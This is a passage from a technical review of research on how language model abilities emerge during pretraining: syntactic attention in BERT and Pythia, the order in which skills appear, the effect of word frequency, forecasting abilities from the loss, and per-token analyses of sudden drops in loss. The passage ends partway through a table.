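The scoring rule did not create these jumps. Both remained when Chen and colleagues replaced the attachment score with the attention weight on the correct word, and BLiMP accuracy with the relative probability of the correct answer. They also remained when the horizontal axis showed how far the weights had moved instead of the number of steps, so a sudden increase in the size of the training steps cannot explain them.

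The order of events fits the idea that grammatical ability depends on syntactic attention, but a comparison of finished models does not support it. Among 25 BERT models that other researchers had trained with different seeds, those with higher attachment scores did not tend to have higher accuracy on BLiMP or lower loss. This may be because grammatical ability requires only a minimum amount of syntactic attention, which all 25 models had reached.

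### Penalising and rewarding syntactic attention

To test for a causal effect, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{MLM}} + \lambda\sum_i\sum_{x_j\in D(x_i)}\gamma(x_i,x_j).$$

Here $L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the ordinary loss on masked tokens, and $D(x_i)$ contains the words whose parent is $x_i$. $\gamma(x_i,x_j)$ is the largest attention weight that any head in any layer gives to the link between $x_i$ and $x_j$, summed over both directions. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention between syntactically linked words, and a negative $\lambda$ rewards it. An automatic parser supplied the links for the training text.

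The table gives averages over three seeds. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, for which the model gets a short extra round of training.

| Syntactic attention | Steps | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100,000 | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Unchanged | 300,000 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Rewarded | 100,000 | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded | 300,000 | 2.17 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
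| Penalised | 100,000 | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalised | 300,000 | 1.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Penalised for 3,000 steps | 100,000 | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Penalised for 3,000 steps | 300,000 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

When the penalty applied throughout training, neither onset was clearly visible, and the model did worse on grammar. By 300,000 steps, its accuracy on BLiMP was 12 points above guessing, compared with 25 points for the ordinary model. Both figures have a standard error of 5 points, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

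Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar, but their results support a weaker claim, since a model without it still kept about half of its advantage over guessing. They acknowledge that the model eventually learns other ways to represent some of the abilities. On GLUE, the penalised model had almost caught up by 300,000 steps, so most of what those tasks measure doesn't seem to need syntactic attention.

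The reward produced the structure early, and the loss initially fell faster, but the model later did much worse than the ordinary one on both the loss and GLUE. Its loss was 2.39, compared with 1.77 for the ordinary model, which means that it gave the hidden token a little over half as much probability (in the geometric mean). Its accuracy on BLiMP was about the same. Its grammatical ability began to rise sharply before the attachment score had levelled off, which again suggests that a certain amount of syntactic attention is enough.

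It is also unclear whether the penalty harmed the model by removing syntax. Words with a syntactic link are often close together, so the penalty also discourages attention to nearby words. Chen and colleagues found that the penalised models did attend less to nearby words. This alone could make a model do badly on grammar, even if it never used syntactic links as such. Penalising attention between words that are equally close but have no syntactic link would help to separate the two explanations.

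Chen and colleagues accept that the real cause could be something closely associated with syntactic attention. But they found that when the penalty moved the structure onset to a different point in training, the capabilities onset still came after it, which supports their view. A common cause could also produce this pattern, but only if it responded to the penalty in the same way as the structure does.

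### Three thousand steps of suppression

Models penalised for syntactic attention during only the first 3,000 steps developed it sooner and more strongly than ordinary models, and their loss at 100,000 steps was slightly lower. This would be unexpected if syntactic attention were simply a prerequisite for grammar, because penalising it early should then at best do no harm.

The structure normally appears at around 20,000 steps, long after the penalty ended, so the benefit must come from what the model learned in the meantime. Chen and colleagues found a clue in the models with a permanent penalty, whose loss began to fall sharply at about 6,000 steps, earlier than in the ordinary models. They call this the onset of an alternative strategy.

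To identify the strategy, Chen and colleagues hid a token in short excerpts of different lengths and measured how well the model restored it. The penalised model improved first on the longest excerpts and then on successively shorter ones. It also concentrated its attention on a few words that were not necessarily the nearest. The researchers infer that the model used a passage's general subject matter instead of local syntax, but caution that attention weights are an imperfect guide to what a model uses.

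"Sudden Drops in the Loss" explains the competition between the two strategies by simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns first. A simple pattern can explain so much of the data that learning a better one brings little further gain. On this view, syntactic attention is the simple pattern, and briefly penalizing it gives the model time to learn other useful associations, which then help it learn syntax.

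The timing does not fit this explanation well. The supposedly simple strategy produces its jump at 20,000 steps, while the alternative can produce one at 6,000. If simplicity bias were the reason, the pull towards syntactic attention would have to hold back the alternative long before the attachment score rises. Chen and colleagues also measured the intrinsic dimension of the model's internal vectors, roughly the number of independent ways they vary. It fell steeply just before the structure onset, as expected if the model was settling on something simple, but then rose until the capabilities onset.

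The benefit is small: the loss improved by 0.02 nats, which raises the probability of the hidden token by about 2 percent. The benefit at 100,000 steps may also be partly luck, because Chen and colleagues tried many durations and picked 3,000 steps, which gave the lowest test loss at that point. By 300,000 steps, the difference from the ordinary model was no longer statistically significant.

Longer penalties had larger effects. Models did worst on every measure when the penalty ended while they were switching to the alternative strategy. When it ended later, the attachment score never jumped, even though the penalty no longer prevented it. These late-release models kept a higher loss than the ordinary model, but Chen and colleagues describe the damage as limited. This is further evidence that the structure helps but is not indispensable.

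The result means that learning one regularity can interfere with learning another. Neither the percolation account's toy models nor the Random Hierarchy Model includes such competition. Learning the classes of an artificial language does not harm a network, whereas BERT apparently can be harmed by learning syntax too early.

### The same jump in left-to-right models

Most current language models, unlike BERT, predict each word from only the words before it. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) looked for syntactic attention in such models. They used Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters and trained small versions of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model. They adapted the attachment score to attention that runs in only one direction.

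The attachment score jumped in both model families. In Pythia, it rose at around 512 million tokens, and accuracy on BLiMP rose sharply immediately afterwards. In a two-layer GPT-2 model, the score rose between 16 and 64 million tokens, but part of the improvement in grammar came earlier. Accuracy on BLiMP had been climbing since 4 million tokens, paused at around the time of the jump, and then climbed again.

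These results replicate the onset outside BERT, but less precisely. Aoyama and Wilcox date the onset to the first checkpoint where the score passes a fixed threshold. Each of Pythia's early checkpoints comes at twice the step number of the one before, so a change between two of them can look more sudden than it was. The onset also moved with the batch size, so it does not depend only on the amount of text. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) points out that batch size has a similar effect on induction heads, but leaves open whether the two events follow the same rules.

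Aoyama and Wilcox also repeated the intervention in two-layer GPT-2 models. With a weak penalty, the attachment score rose briefly and then fell almost to zero. With a penalty ten times as strong, it hardly rose. From the point where the jump normally happens, the unpenalised model did best on BLiMP, followed by the weakly penalised model and then the strongly penalised one.

A causal effect would produce this result, but the comparison involves only three models, and chance alone would put them in this order one time in six. The penalty also has the same weakness as in BERT, since it discourages attention to nearby words as well as syntactically related ones.

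Aoyama and Wilcox mainly study how well language models predict the time people take to read each word. The fit is best at about the time specialised heads appear, and then usually gets worse. Penalising syntactic attention during training generally improved the final fit. But when they switched off single heads in trained models, the effect was not reliably related to how syntactic the head was. Intervening during training can therefore reveal an influence that intervening afterwards misses. The fit to reading times is also another example of a trait that gets worse when syntactic attention develops.

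### When different parts of grammar appear

An average over many grammar tests can hide differences between them. In Chen and colleagues' BERT models, accuracy on some BLiMP tests fell at the structure onset. Van der Wal and colleagues found that gender agreement, such as matching "herself" to a woman, began to improve between steps 100 and 1,000 in the Pythia runs with different seeds.

Simple classifiers trained to read parts of speech and syntactic links from the models' internal vectors began to improve only at around step 1,000, then improved rapidly until about step 10,000. A test of grammar can therefore improve before most of the syntactic information is easy to find inside the model. Gender agreement may not need much syntax, because a model can learn a lot about it from which names and pronouns tend to occur together. The grammar test and the classifiers each improved on a similar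 schedule in all the seeds.

A harder test requires the model to match a verb to a subject some words earlier. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb agrees with "keys", although the nearer noun, "cabinet", is singular. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, gave such sentences to ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters each. Up to training step 512, every model scored below 2 percent. By step 2,000, the median score was 96.9 percent and the lowest was 88.5 percent.

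Some of this jump comes from the scoring. A model gets credit only if it is right about both the singular and plural versions of a sentence. At steps 256 and 512, the models always preferred the singular verb, so they were right half the time but scored almost nothing. But the probabilities also changed a great deal. At step 2,000, the right verb form was typically about 28 times as probable as the wrong one.

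In Pythia, syntactic attention appears at about step 250, and this kind of agreement appears between steps 512 and 2,000. That order is consistent with syntactic attention causing the agreement. But van der Wal and colleagues note that induction heads and several other circuits form at nearly the same time, so timing alone can't show that syntactic attention is the cause.

Yao and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network responsible for agreement. They replaced the activity of individual heads and neurons with its average, or with the activity from the sentence with the other subject, and measured how the preference for the right verb changed. In a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, two heads in layer 15 at first carried information about the subject to the verb. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 99.0 percent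 at step 2,000 to 94.8 percent at the end of training.

The leading heads changed in the smaller models too, and none of these models had the same top three heads at the end of training as at step 2,000. Many of the important neurons stayed the same, although the circuit generally needed fewer of them as training went on. Yao and colleagues suspect that the early circuit serves as scaffolding for the later one, but they haven't tested this.

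If later abilities depend on syntax, they probably don't depend on particular heads. The information about the subject lasts, and some part of the network continues to deliver it to the verb. The attachment score allows for this because it is based on whichever heads do best at each checkpoint. But a researcher who removed a head from a finished model and saw no effect might wrongly conclude that the head hadn't mattered earlier in training.

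Syntactic attention also looks more like a collection of separate skills, as in the quanta account, than like one structure that many abilities share. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) measured how strongly the critical word in a BLiMP sentence attends to the earlier word that determines its form. When a model began to generalise, this attention rose mainly in a small number of heads, which differed from one grammatical phenomenon to another. In other layers, it stayed the same or fell. These results do not explain why the skills appear so close together in BERT.

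Part of the answer could be that all language models pass through similar stages, whatever their internal structure. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared over 1,400 checkpoints of transformers and of two architectures without attention heads, Mamba and RWKV. In all of them, the predictions first reflected how common each word is, and then increasingly how often it follows the preceding words, over longer and longer sequences. When the three architectures were trained on the same data in the same order, their predictions were highly correlated from training step 80.

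Although these stages concern word statistics rather than syntax, learning the statistics of longer word sequences helps with some grammar tests. A rise in grammatical ability could therefore partly reflect a stage that even a network without attention heads goes through. Tracking subject-verb agreement during the training of Mamba or RWKV, which have no attention heads, would test this directly. If agreement appeared just as abruptly in these models, syntactic attention would be one way to learn grammar but not a requirement.

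## What decides the order and timing of new abilities?

If models with and without attention heads pass through similar stages, the training text may largely determine what a model learns first. The explanations described so far differ on which property of the text matters, and in the training account, chance also plays a part.

| Factor | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Use frequency | Skills that help with more of the text come first, at nearly the same time in every run. |
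| Prerequisites | A skill waits for the slowest of the skills it builds on. |
| Depth of rules | When a model generates text, it learns low-level rules first, and each higher level takes several times as much data. |
| Connectivity | Abilities that rely on the same concepts improve once enough links join those concepts, which takes longer for larger classes. |
| Chance | The order and timing differ between runs with different seeds. |

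Several of these factors can operate at once.

### Ninety-one tasks in ten models

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, compared open models from four families, including Pythia and OLMo-2. The models have 410 million to 13 billion parameters and differ in training data. Their "implicit curriculum hypothesis" is that skills appear in a stable order, with components before the tasks built from them, even though nobody sorted the training data by difficulty.

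The researchers wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, turning "run" into "running", translating a word or naming a country's capital. Another 38 tasks are composites that chain such operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", which requires both the right word form and capital letters. All tasks were scored by exact match. They tested about 20 checkpoints of each model from the first trillion training tokens, or from the whole training run if it was shorter. They dated each ability to the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold, set at 80 percent in the main comparison.

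Copying and simple pronoun questions came first in all the models. Changing between capital and small letters came next, then word forms, then translation and other tasks that require knowledge, and finally a long tail of harder tasks. The rank correlation between two models' orders, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. (The text mentions nine models, but the table lists ten, which is the number that gives 45 pairs.)

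This agreement depends on the fixed threshold. When Liu and colleagues instead dated an ability to the point where a model reached half of its own best score on the task, the mean correlation fell to 0.53. At 80 percent of the best score, it was 0.50. They suggest that relative thresholds are misleading for weak models, which is plausible because a model whose best score is 4 percent passes the halfway mark at 2 percent, when it still can't do the task.

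But a fixed threshold mixes up when a model learns a task with whether it learns the task at all. Tasks that a model never learned all share last place in its order. If two models failed to learn the same 30 tasks out of 90 and learned the other 60 in unrelated orders, their rank correlation would still be 0.69. Some of the 0.81 could therefore come from models failing to learn the same tasks. Comparing only the tasks that both models learned would show how stable their order is.

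We also can't tell from a stable order alone what causes it. Liu and colleagues didn't measure how often each skill helps to predict the training text, so copying may come before translation because it is more useful, because it takes fewer steps, or both.

### Composite tasks and their components

In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task appeared no earlier than its components. In 19 cases it appeared before one of them, which Liu and colleagues call a weak inversion, and in 3 it appeared before both, a strong inversion. It is unclear what the 76 cases are, because there are only 38 composite tasks, and counting every combination of composite, component and model, as they propose in their method section, would give several hundred.

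If a composite and its two components appeared in random order, the composite would come last only a third of the time and first just as often. The observed tendency is much stronger, but the counting rule inflates it by treating ties and composites that a model never learns as following the predicted order. Twelve of the 38 composites require spelling a whole word backwards, and accuracy on such tasks usually stayed at zero throughout training.

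Components would also reach a given accuracy before their composite if every ability grew smoothly and learning the components didn't make the composite any easier to learn. By the product formula, two equally hard components must each reach 89 percent accuracy before the composite reaches 80 percent. If both components improve at a constant rate from 0 to 100 percent over 500 billion tokens, they reach 80 percent at 400 billion tokens, and the composite reaches it at 447 billion.

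If solving a composite question always requires solving both components, accuracy on the composite can't exceed accuracy on either component, so it can't cross a fixed threshold before either of them does. The predicted order therefore follows largely from how the tasks are built.

The inversions are more informative because in them models sometimes solve a composite without first mastering its components in the form tested. All three strong inversions involve finding a first letter. In the paper's example of the simple task, the model must find the first letter of a whole sentence, whereas the composites start from a single word, which may be easier. When the task is to translate a word and give its first letter, the model could also guess, since many English and French words with the same meaning share a first letter.

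The order also does not show that any ability appeared suddenly. Liu and colleagues report a gap of roughly 20 billion tokens between checkpoints, although 20 evenly spaced checkpoints over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart. With either spacing, an ability that takes 15 billion tokens to develop could look as abrupt as one that takes 1 billion. In Pythia, syntactic attention and subject-verb agreement both appear within the first 4 billion tokens, which is less than either gap.

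### Learning curves of related tasks

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict the whole learning curve of a composite task from the curves of other tasks. For each task, they averaged the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt to get a "function vector". A regression then predicted the missing curve, relying most on tasks with similar vectors. The average $R^2$ ranged from about 0.68 to 0.84 across models.

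This $R^2$ is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, so it does not measure errors in their overall level. The average error was 7 to 20 percentage points. When the regression could use only simple tasks, the error grew by 13.5 points on average. For the largest OLMo-2 model, the error rose from 10 to 24 points even though $R^2$ improved slightly.

The method isn't a forecast of future abilities, because it requires the model to have some ability on the task already. Liu and colleagues calculated the vectors only from prompts that the model had answered correctly. The other tasks' curves also come from the same training run, and some of those tasks are closely related. For example, the curve for translating French words into uppercase English can be based partly on the curve for translating them into lowercase English. The result still suggests that the model learns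 tasks with similar internal activity on similar schedules, as one would expect if the tasks share part of a mechanism.

### Dependencies between skills

Changing the training data is a better test of prerequisites. *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Mayee Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines one skill as a prerequisite for another if training on the first reduces the amount of data needed to learn the second. Chen and colleagues build a graph of these dependencies by training a model briefly on each skill alone and on each pair of skills, then comparing the results.

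The graph then guides the choice of training data. If $A_{ij}$ is the strength with which skill $i$ helps skill $j$, skill $i$ gets a share of the next round's data proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\eta\sum_{\tau}\sum_j A_{ij}\,L_j(\tau)\Big),$$

where $L_j(\tau)$ is the loss on skill $j$ in round $\tau$, the first sum covers the most recent rounds, and $\eta$ sets how strongly the shares respond. A skill gets more data if it helps with others that the model still does badly.

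This definition captures the composite parity experiment's finding that training on one problem can make another learnable. Comparing when two scores cross a threshold doesn't capture this. But testing all pairs takes a lot of compute. The 91 tasks of Liu and colleagues would require 4,095 runs for the pairs alone, though *Skill-it!* reports that a graph found with a small model can guide the training of a larger one. Researchers have used the method mainly to choose data for further training of existing models, so it doesn't establish which dependencies shape training on general web text.

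### Stable order, variable timing

The stable order is compatible with the random timing in Baherwani and colleagues' Pythia runs, because random delays mostly swap abilities that typically appear at similar times. A correlation of 0.81 allows many such swaps.

The two studies also used different models. Baherwani and colleagues' largest models had 410 million parameters, which is where Liu and colleagues' range begins.

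Another difference is that Baherwani and colleagues measured when models succeeded on single prompts, while Liu and colleagues averaged over a task's questions. If 100 questions became solvable at times drawn independently from the same normal distribution, the time when 80 were solvable would vary between runs only about a seventh as much as the time for one question. The real reduction must be smaller, because different prompts for the same task partly rely on the same attention heads. Widely spaced checkpoints hide more of the variation, since they are too far apart to show a random delay of a few billion tokens.

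Evidence from a larger model suggests that chance may matter less at that scale, even for single predictions. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens of real text in three runs of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In the selected examples they show, the loss on the same token fell at a similar time in each run. But many tokens of ordinary text are easier to predict than the answer to a reasoning task.

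Liu and colleagues had only one run of each model, so they couldn't separate the effect of the seed from that of the data or architecture. The ten Pythia runs with 410 million parameters would make this possible. If the order of the 91 tasks agreed much better between those runs than between model families, the disagreement between families would come mostly from the models and their data.

### Frequency and timing

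The closest thing to a direct test of frequency looks at when models learn facts. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) paired the right answer to each factual prompt with a wrong one. He measured how strongly the training text favours the right answer by counting single words, word pairs and word triples. After calibrating the method on some facts, he predicted when Pythia models would learn others. He treated a fact as learned once the model's preference for the right answer rose above a threshold and stayed there.

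The predictions covered models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with nine or ten runs of each. The median error was between 0.77 and 0.96 doublings of the number of training steps, or a factor of 1.7 to 1.9. This was better than predicting the same time for every fact. Text statistics collected before training therefore help predict timing, even in small models where chance plays a part.

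Picozzi measures how clearly the text favours one answer over another, so this isn't quite a test of use frequency. A common fact can have only a small advantage if the wrong alternative is common too. Facts are also simpler than skills such as addition, whose relevant examples are hard to count.

A second experiment shows that frequency can't be the only factor. Picozzi trained models on an artificial language and randomly gave otherwise identical facts either shallow or deep evidence. With deep evidence, only the statistics of longer word sequences distinguish the two answers. Models took about 4.3 times as many steps to learn facts with deep evidence, judging by the facts they learned earliest (the 10th to 20th percentiles). In a further experiment with three transformer designs and two artificial languages, the ratio was between 1.75 and 2.86.

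Random assignment makes this good evidence that depth causes the delay. The delay fits the Random Hierarchy Model's prediction that relations across longer stretches of text take more data to learn, although depth here means the length of a word sequence rather than the number of nested rules. The training account could also explain the delay, because a longer context gives the model more positions to search. Picozzi found that, with deep evidence, the relative probabilities of the two answers began to move no later but took longer to settle in favour of the right one.

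Other studies of how models learn facts find that frequency matters but doesn't fully determine the outcome. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that models are more likely to recall frequent facts, and that this relationship appears early in training and then gets stronger. In *LMEnt* (2025), a model kept learning and forgetting facts throughout training. It learned the largest share in the last 20,000 steps, when the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, was lowest. The quanta account's derivation leaves out forgetting and changes in the learning rate, so its predicted timing for a skill might be wrong even if we knew exactly how often the skill is used.

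### Forecasts from the training loss

A developer who doesn't know the relevant frequencies can track a model's progress by its training loss. Picozzi compared how many of 300 facts Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters had learned. At equal loss on held-out text, the two models' counts typically differed by about 2, roughly a third of the difference at equal training steps. Du and colleagues likewise found that models of different sizes perform similarly at the same loss. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the correspondence between loss and ability holds across architectures and even tokenizers, as long as the training data stays the same.

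But a developer can't infer the shape of an ability curve from the loss alone. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance was a smooth, predictable function of the loss on only 18 (39 percent). On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, was very noisy, showed no trend, or rose in an S-shaped "breakthrough". Only the S-shaped rises resemble abrupt gains, so the result doesn't mean that most abilities appear suddenly.

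The 39 percent also depends on the experimental setup, not only on the tasks. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, improved predictably in one set of experiments but changed direction in another that used fewer answer options. Lourie and colleagues also found that, on a conversational question-answering test, which of two training datasets looked better depended on whether they measured the loss on web text or on computer code.

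An ability is hardest to forecast before it has appeared, when every available model still performs at chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found an early signal in finetuning, a short round of extra training on the task itself. Finetuned models perform above chance at a higher pretraining loss than models without finetuning, and more finetuning data lets still weaker models do so.

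They describe performance at pretraining loss $L$ after finetuning on $D$ examples as

$$A\max\big(E(D)-L,\,0\big)+B, \qquad E(D)=k(\log D)^{\alpha}+C.$$

Here $B$ is performance before the ability appears, $A$ is the slope afterwards, and $E(D)$ is the loss at which the curve bends. The other letters are fitted constants. Reducing $D$ to the few examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast for models without finetuning.

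Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and compared its forecasts with the results of models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats of the loss at the actual bend. On MMLU, they could predict the bend using only checkpoints trained with 4.3 times less compute than the ability required. The figure was 3.9 on GSM8K, but only 1.9 and 2.3 on the other two tasks. They used these four tasks to compare versions of the formula, so it may be less accurate on new tasks.

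An error of 0.1 nats can also be large in practice. For a hard programming test, Snell and colleagues predicted that Llama 2, a model family from Meta, would start to improve at about 325 billion parameters. They couldn't check this forecast because the largest Llama 2 has only 70 billion. They estimate that the loss differs by only about 0.15 nats between the two sizes, so at that scale an error of 0.1 nats would correspond to a nearly threefold difference in model size.

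The method predicts a threshold but doesn't identify what the model has to learn to cross it. Snell and colleagues don't know whether finetuning speeds up a change inside the model or makes an existing ability usable. In the second case, the model would resemble Park and colleagues' image models, which could draw a small blue circle before ordinary prompts produced one.

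## Does a smooth average loss conceal many small jumps?

The quanta account explains the smooth training loss as the sum of many small jumps. An older explanation, from Sharma and Kaplan's *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020), involves no jumps. It treats learning as function approximation, in which larger networks fit the same function more closely.

*A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling* (2023) gives a short version of the argument. Suppose that the data fills a space with $d$ dimensions. A network with $N$ parameters can fit about $N$ points accurately. If these points form an even grid, the distance between neighbours is $h \propto N^{-1/d}$. Between the points, the network's output follows straight segments, so it misses a curved function by an amount proportional to $h^2$. The squared error is therefore

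$$L \propto h^4 \propto N^{-4/d}.$$

With $d = 8$, for example, using sixteen times as many parameters cuts the error to a quarter. The whole grid gets finer at once, so we would expect every prediction to improve a little with each increase in size.

The formula is an upper limit on the error, so the error can fall faster than the formula implies when the function is unusually simple. Sharma and Kaplan also consider data made of independent parts, where the part with the most dimensions sets the exponent. A network could then have separate skills and still improve gradually at each.

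### Two histories with the same curve

Suppose that a network learns one skill every thousand steps, and that the $n$-th skill lowers the average loss by $1/(n(n+1))$. If the excess loss starts at 1, then after $n$ skills it is

$$1 - \sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k(k+1)} = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

| Skills learned | Size of the latest jump | Remaining excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
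| 10 | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The hundredth jump removes only about 1 percent of the remaining loss, too little to see on a plot. A second network with no separate skills could have a loss that falls continuously on every token, with an average excess of $1/(t+1)$ after $t$ thousand steps. Checkpoints saved every thousand steps would give the same curve for both networks, so a smooth average is not evidence for either account.

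The same thing happens in a real network. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, trained one on 64 parity problems of different frequencies. The average loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on a typical single problem. For ordinary text, nobody knows the separate problems in advance, so researchers need another way to break down the average.

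### Curves for single tokens

The simplest way to check is to follow the loss on each token as models get larger. Michaud and colleagues did this for about 10 million tokens across Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. Most tokens improved at several model sizes, and some of the sharp drops could be noise. Unlike the losses in the parity data, the token losses also didn't separate into a solved and an unsolved group.

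Repeated runs can rule out some of the noise, at least when we look at how loss changes over training. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained a model with 124 million parameters five times, with different starting weights and data orders, and followed a million tokens through 222 checkpoints per run. The loss on individual tokens often rose or fell suddenly, and tended to do so at similar points in every run. Typically, a token's curve was closer to its own curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93 percent of other tokens. But a gradual curve can be as reproducible as an abrupt one, so this figure doesn't measure how many tokens jump.

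Neither account, in its simplest form, includes forgetting, so neither explains why the loss rises on some tokens. These rises are not rare. *Rho-1* (2024) reports that the loss rose on 12 percent of tokens during continued training of a model with about 1 billion parameters on mathematical text.

Wang and colleagues made the most direct attempt to connect single tokens with the scaling curve. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and described the loss on each validation token $i$ by an S-shaped curve,

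$$\ell_i(t) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i\left[1-\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda_i(t-\tau_i)}}\right],$$

where $\tau_i$ is the time of the drop, $\Delta_i$ its size, $\lambda_i$ its sharpness and $\ell_i^{\text{post}}$ the loss afterwards. The average of the fitted curves closely matched the actual loss. Wang and colleagues then gave every token the same average drop and kept only its individual timing. They could still reconstruct how fast the overall loss fell at each stage. The same method worked for 50 runs with different amounts of data and for 60 models of different sizes.

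This is good evidence that the shape of the scaling curve depends mainly on when tokens improve. The estimated times are informative, because in a further experiment a smaller model's validation loss fell 11 percent faster when it trained on more text rich in tokens about to improve.

However, they don't show that tokens improve abruptly. The formula assumes one main transition per token, and with a small $\lambda_i$ it describes a slow decline just as well. Wang and colleagues argue against gradual decline by showing example curves, but they chose many of these for their strong signal. A fairer test would fit both an S-curve and a gradual curve, such as a power law, to each token's loss and compare their errors on checkpoints left out of the fit. Wang and colleagues have released the curves of a million tokens, so others could run this test.

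Wang and colleagues found that late drops looked much like early ones. If the drops really have the same shape throughout training, this fits poorly with the simplest version of the quanta account. In the solvable parity model, a skill that is a hundred times rarer starts to improve a hundred times later and takes a hundred times as long to improve. The finding is closer to the Domino model, in which each skill takes the same time to learn.

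### When one token needs several skills

A token whose loss falls in stages could still depend on skills that the network learns abruptly. Minniti and colleagues built a parity task where this happens. The answer is 0 if two separate parities are both 1, and otherwise 1. Before learning either parity, the network can reach a loss of 0.81 bits (a bit is 0.69 nats) by learning that the answer is 1 three-quarters of the time. Learning one parity lowers the loss to 0.5 bits, because the answer must be 1 when that parity is 0 and is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when that parity is 1. Learning both lowers it to zero. In the example they show, the network learned one parity by step 750, and the loss then stayed near 0.5 bits for more than 10,000 steps before falling again.

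With dozens of skills instead of two, the stages would be too small to see. A gradual curve for a single token could then reflect either smooth learning or many small jumps, just as the average over all tokens could, so researchers need a way to identify the skills behind it.

### Grouping tokens by their gradients

Michaud and colleagues tried to identify them from gradients. The gradient of a token's loss is a list of numbers that describes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. If the model uses the same mechanism for two predictions, the two gradients should be similar. The procedure has four steps:

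1. Take the smallest Pythia model and choose 10,000 tokens from held-out text to which it gives a probability above 90 percent. Leave out tokens that it could predict by copying a sequence from earlier in the text.
2. Calculate the gradient for each token, using only the attention and feed-forward weights, and scale it to length 1.
3. Measure the angle between every pair of gradients.
4. Use spectral clustering, an algorithm that puts similar items together, to divide the tokens into a chosen number of groups, such as 400.

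Many of the groups made sense. In one, the model continued a numerical sequence, and the right answers were different numbers. In most groups, the model had to predict the same token each time, but usually for a consistent reason. In a second model, trained on simple children's stories, one group contained commas after phrases such as "All of a sudden", and another contained nouns that had already appeared in the story.

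Given Pythia's scaling exponent of 0.083, the quanta account also predicts that the size of the $k$-th largest group should fall as $k^{-1.08}$. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of $-1.24$ and put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so they consider the result compatible with the theory.

This is weak confirmation, because the scaling exponent is the measured exponent minus 1. A measurement of 1.24 implies a scaling exponent of 0.24, about three times the actual one. Halving the excess loss would then take about 18 times as many quanta, rather than more than 4,000 times as many. The method also failed on the parity data, where the exponent is known to be $-1.4$ and the method gave about $-1.1$.

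The algorithm returns as many groups as the researcher asks for, even if the underlying skills blend into each other, so it could not have shown that there are no quanta. It could have produced meaningless groups, but most were coherent. However, all the gradients come from one finished model, so coherent groups are not evidence that the model learned anything suddenly. The selected tokens are also unrepresentative, because the model predicts them almost perfectly, whereas most of the average loss comes from tokens to which it gives a probability of about 3 percent or less.

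### Splitting the loss by direction

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, follow the training process itself. Training moves the network through a space with one dimension for each weight. Their method, POLCA, splits each token's change in loss by the direction of this movement:

1. At regular intervals, find the direction in which the slope of the average loss changes fastest, at right angles to the directions already chosen.
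2. For each token $x$ and direction $b$, multiply the slope of the loss along $b$ by the distance that the weights moved along $b$ between two checkpoints. If $g_x$ is the gradient of the token's loss and $m$ is the change in the weights, the result is

$$(b\cdot g_x)\,(b\cdot m).$$

3. Add a small correction for curvature and sum the results over training. This gives one curve for each token and direction.
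4. For each direction, group the tokens whose curves have similar shapes.

Suppose that between two checkpoints, movement in one direction lowers a token's loss by 0.3 and movement in another raises it by 0.2. The ordinary loss curve shows only a drop of 0.1, while POLCA recovers both changes.

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried this on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer by position, but did not separate cases with a carry from cases without one. Carries made up at most 51 percent of a group, compared with 97 percent with POLCA.

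They then counted hidden breakthroughs, meaning groups whose curves changed most sharply after step 1,000, when the average loss had already flattened:

| Curves used for grouping | Highest share of carries in a group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
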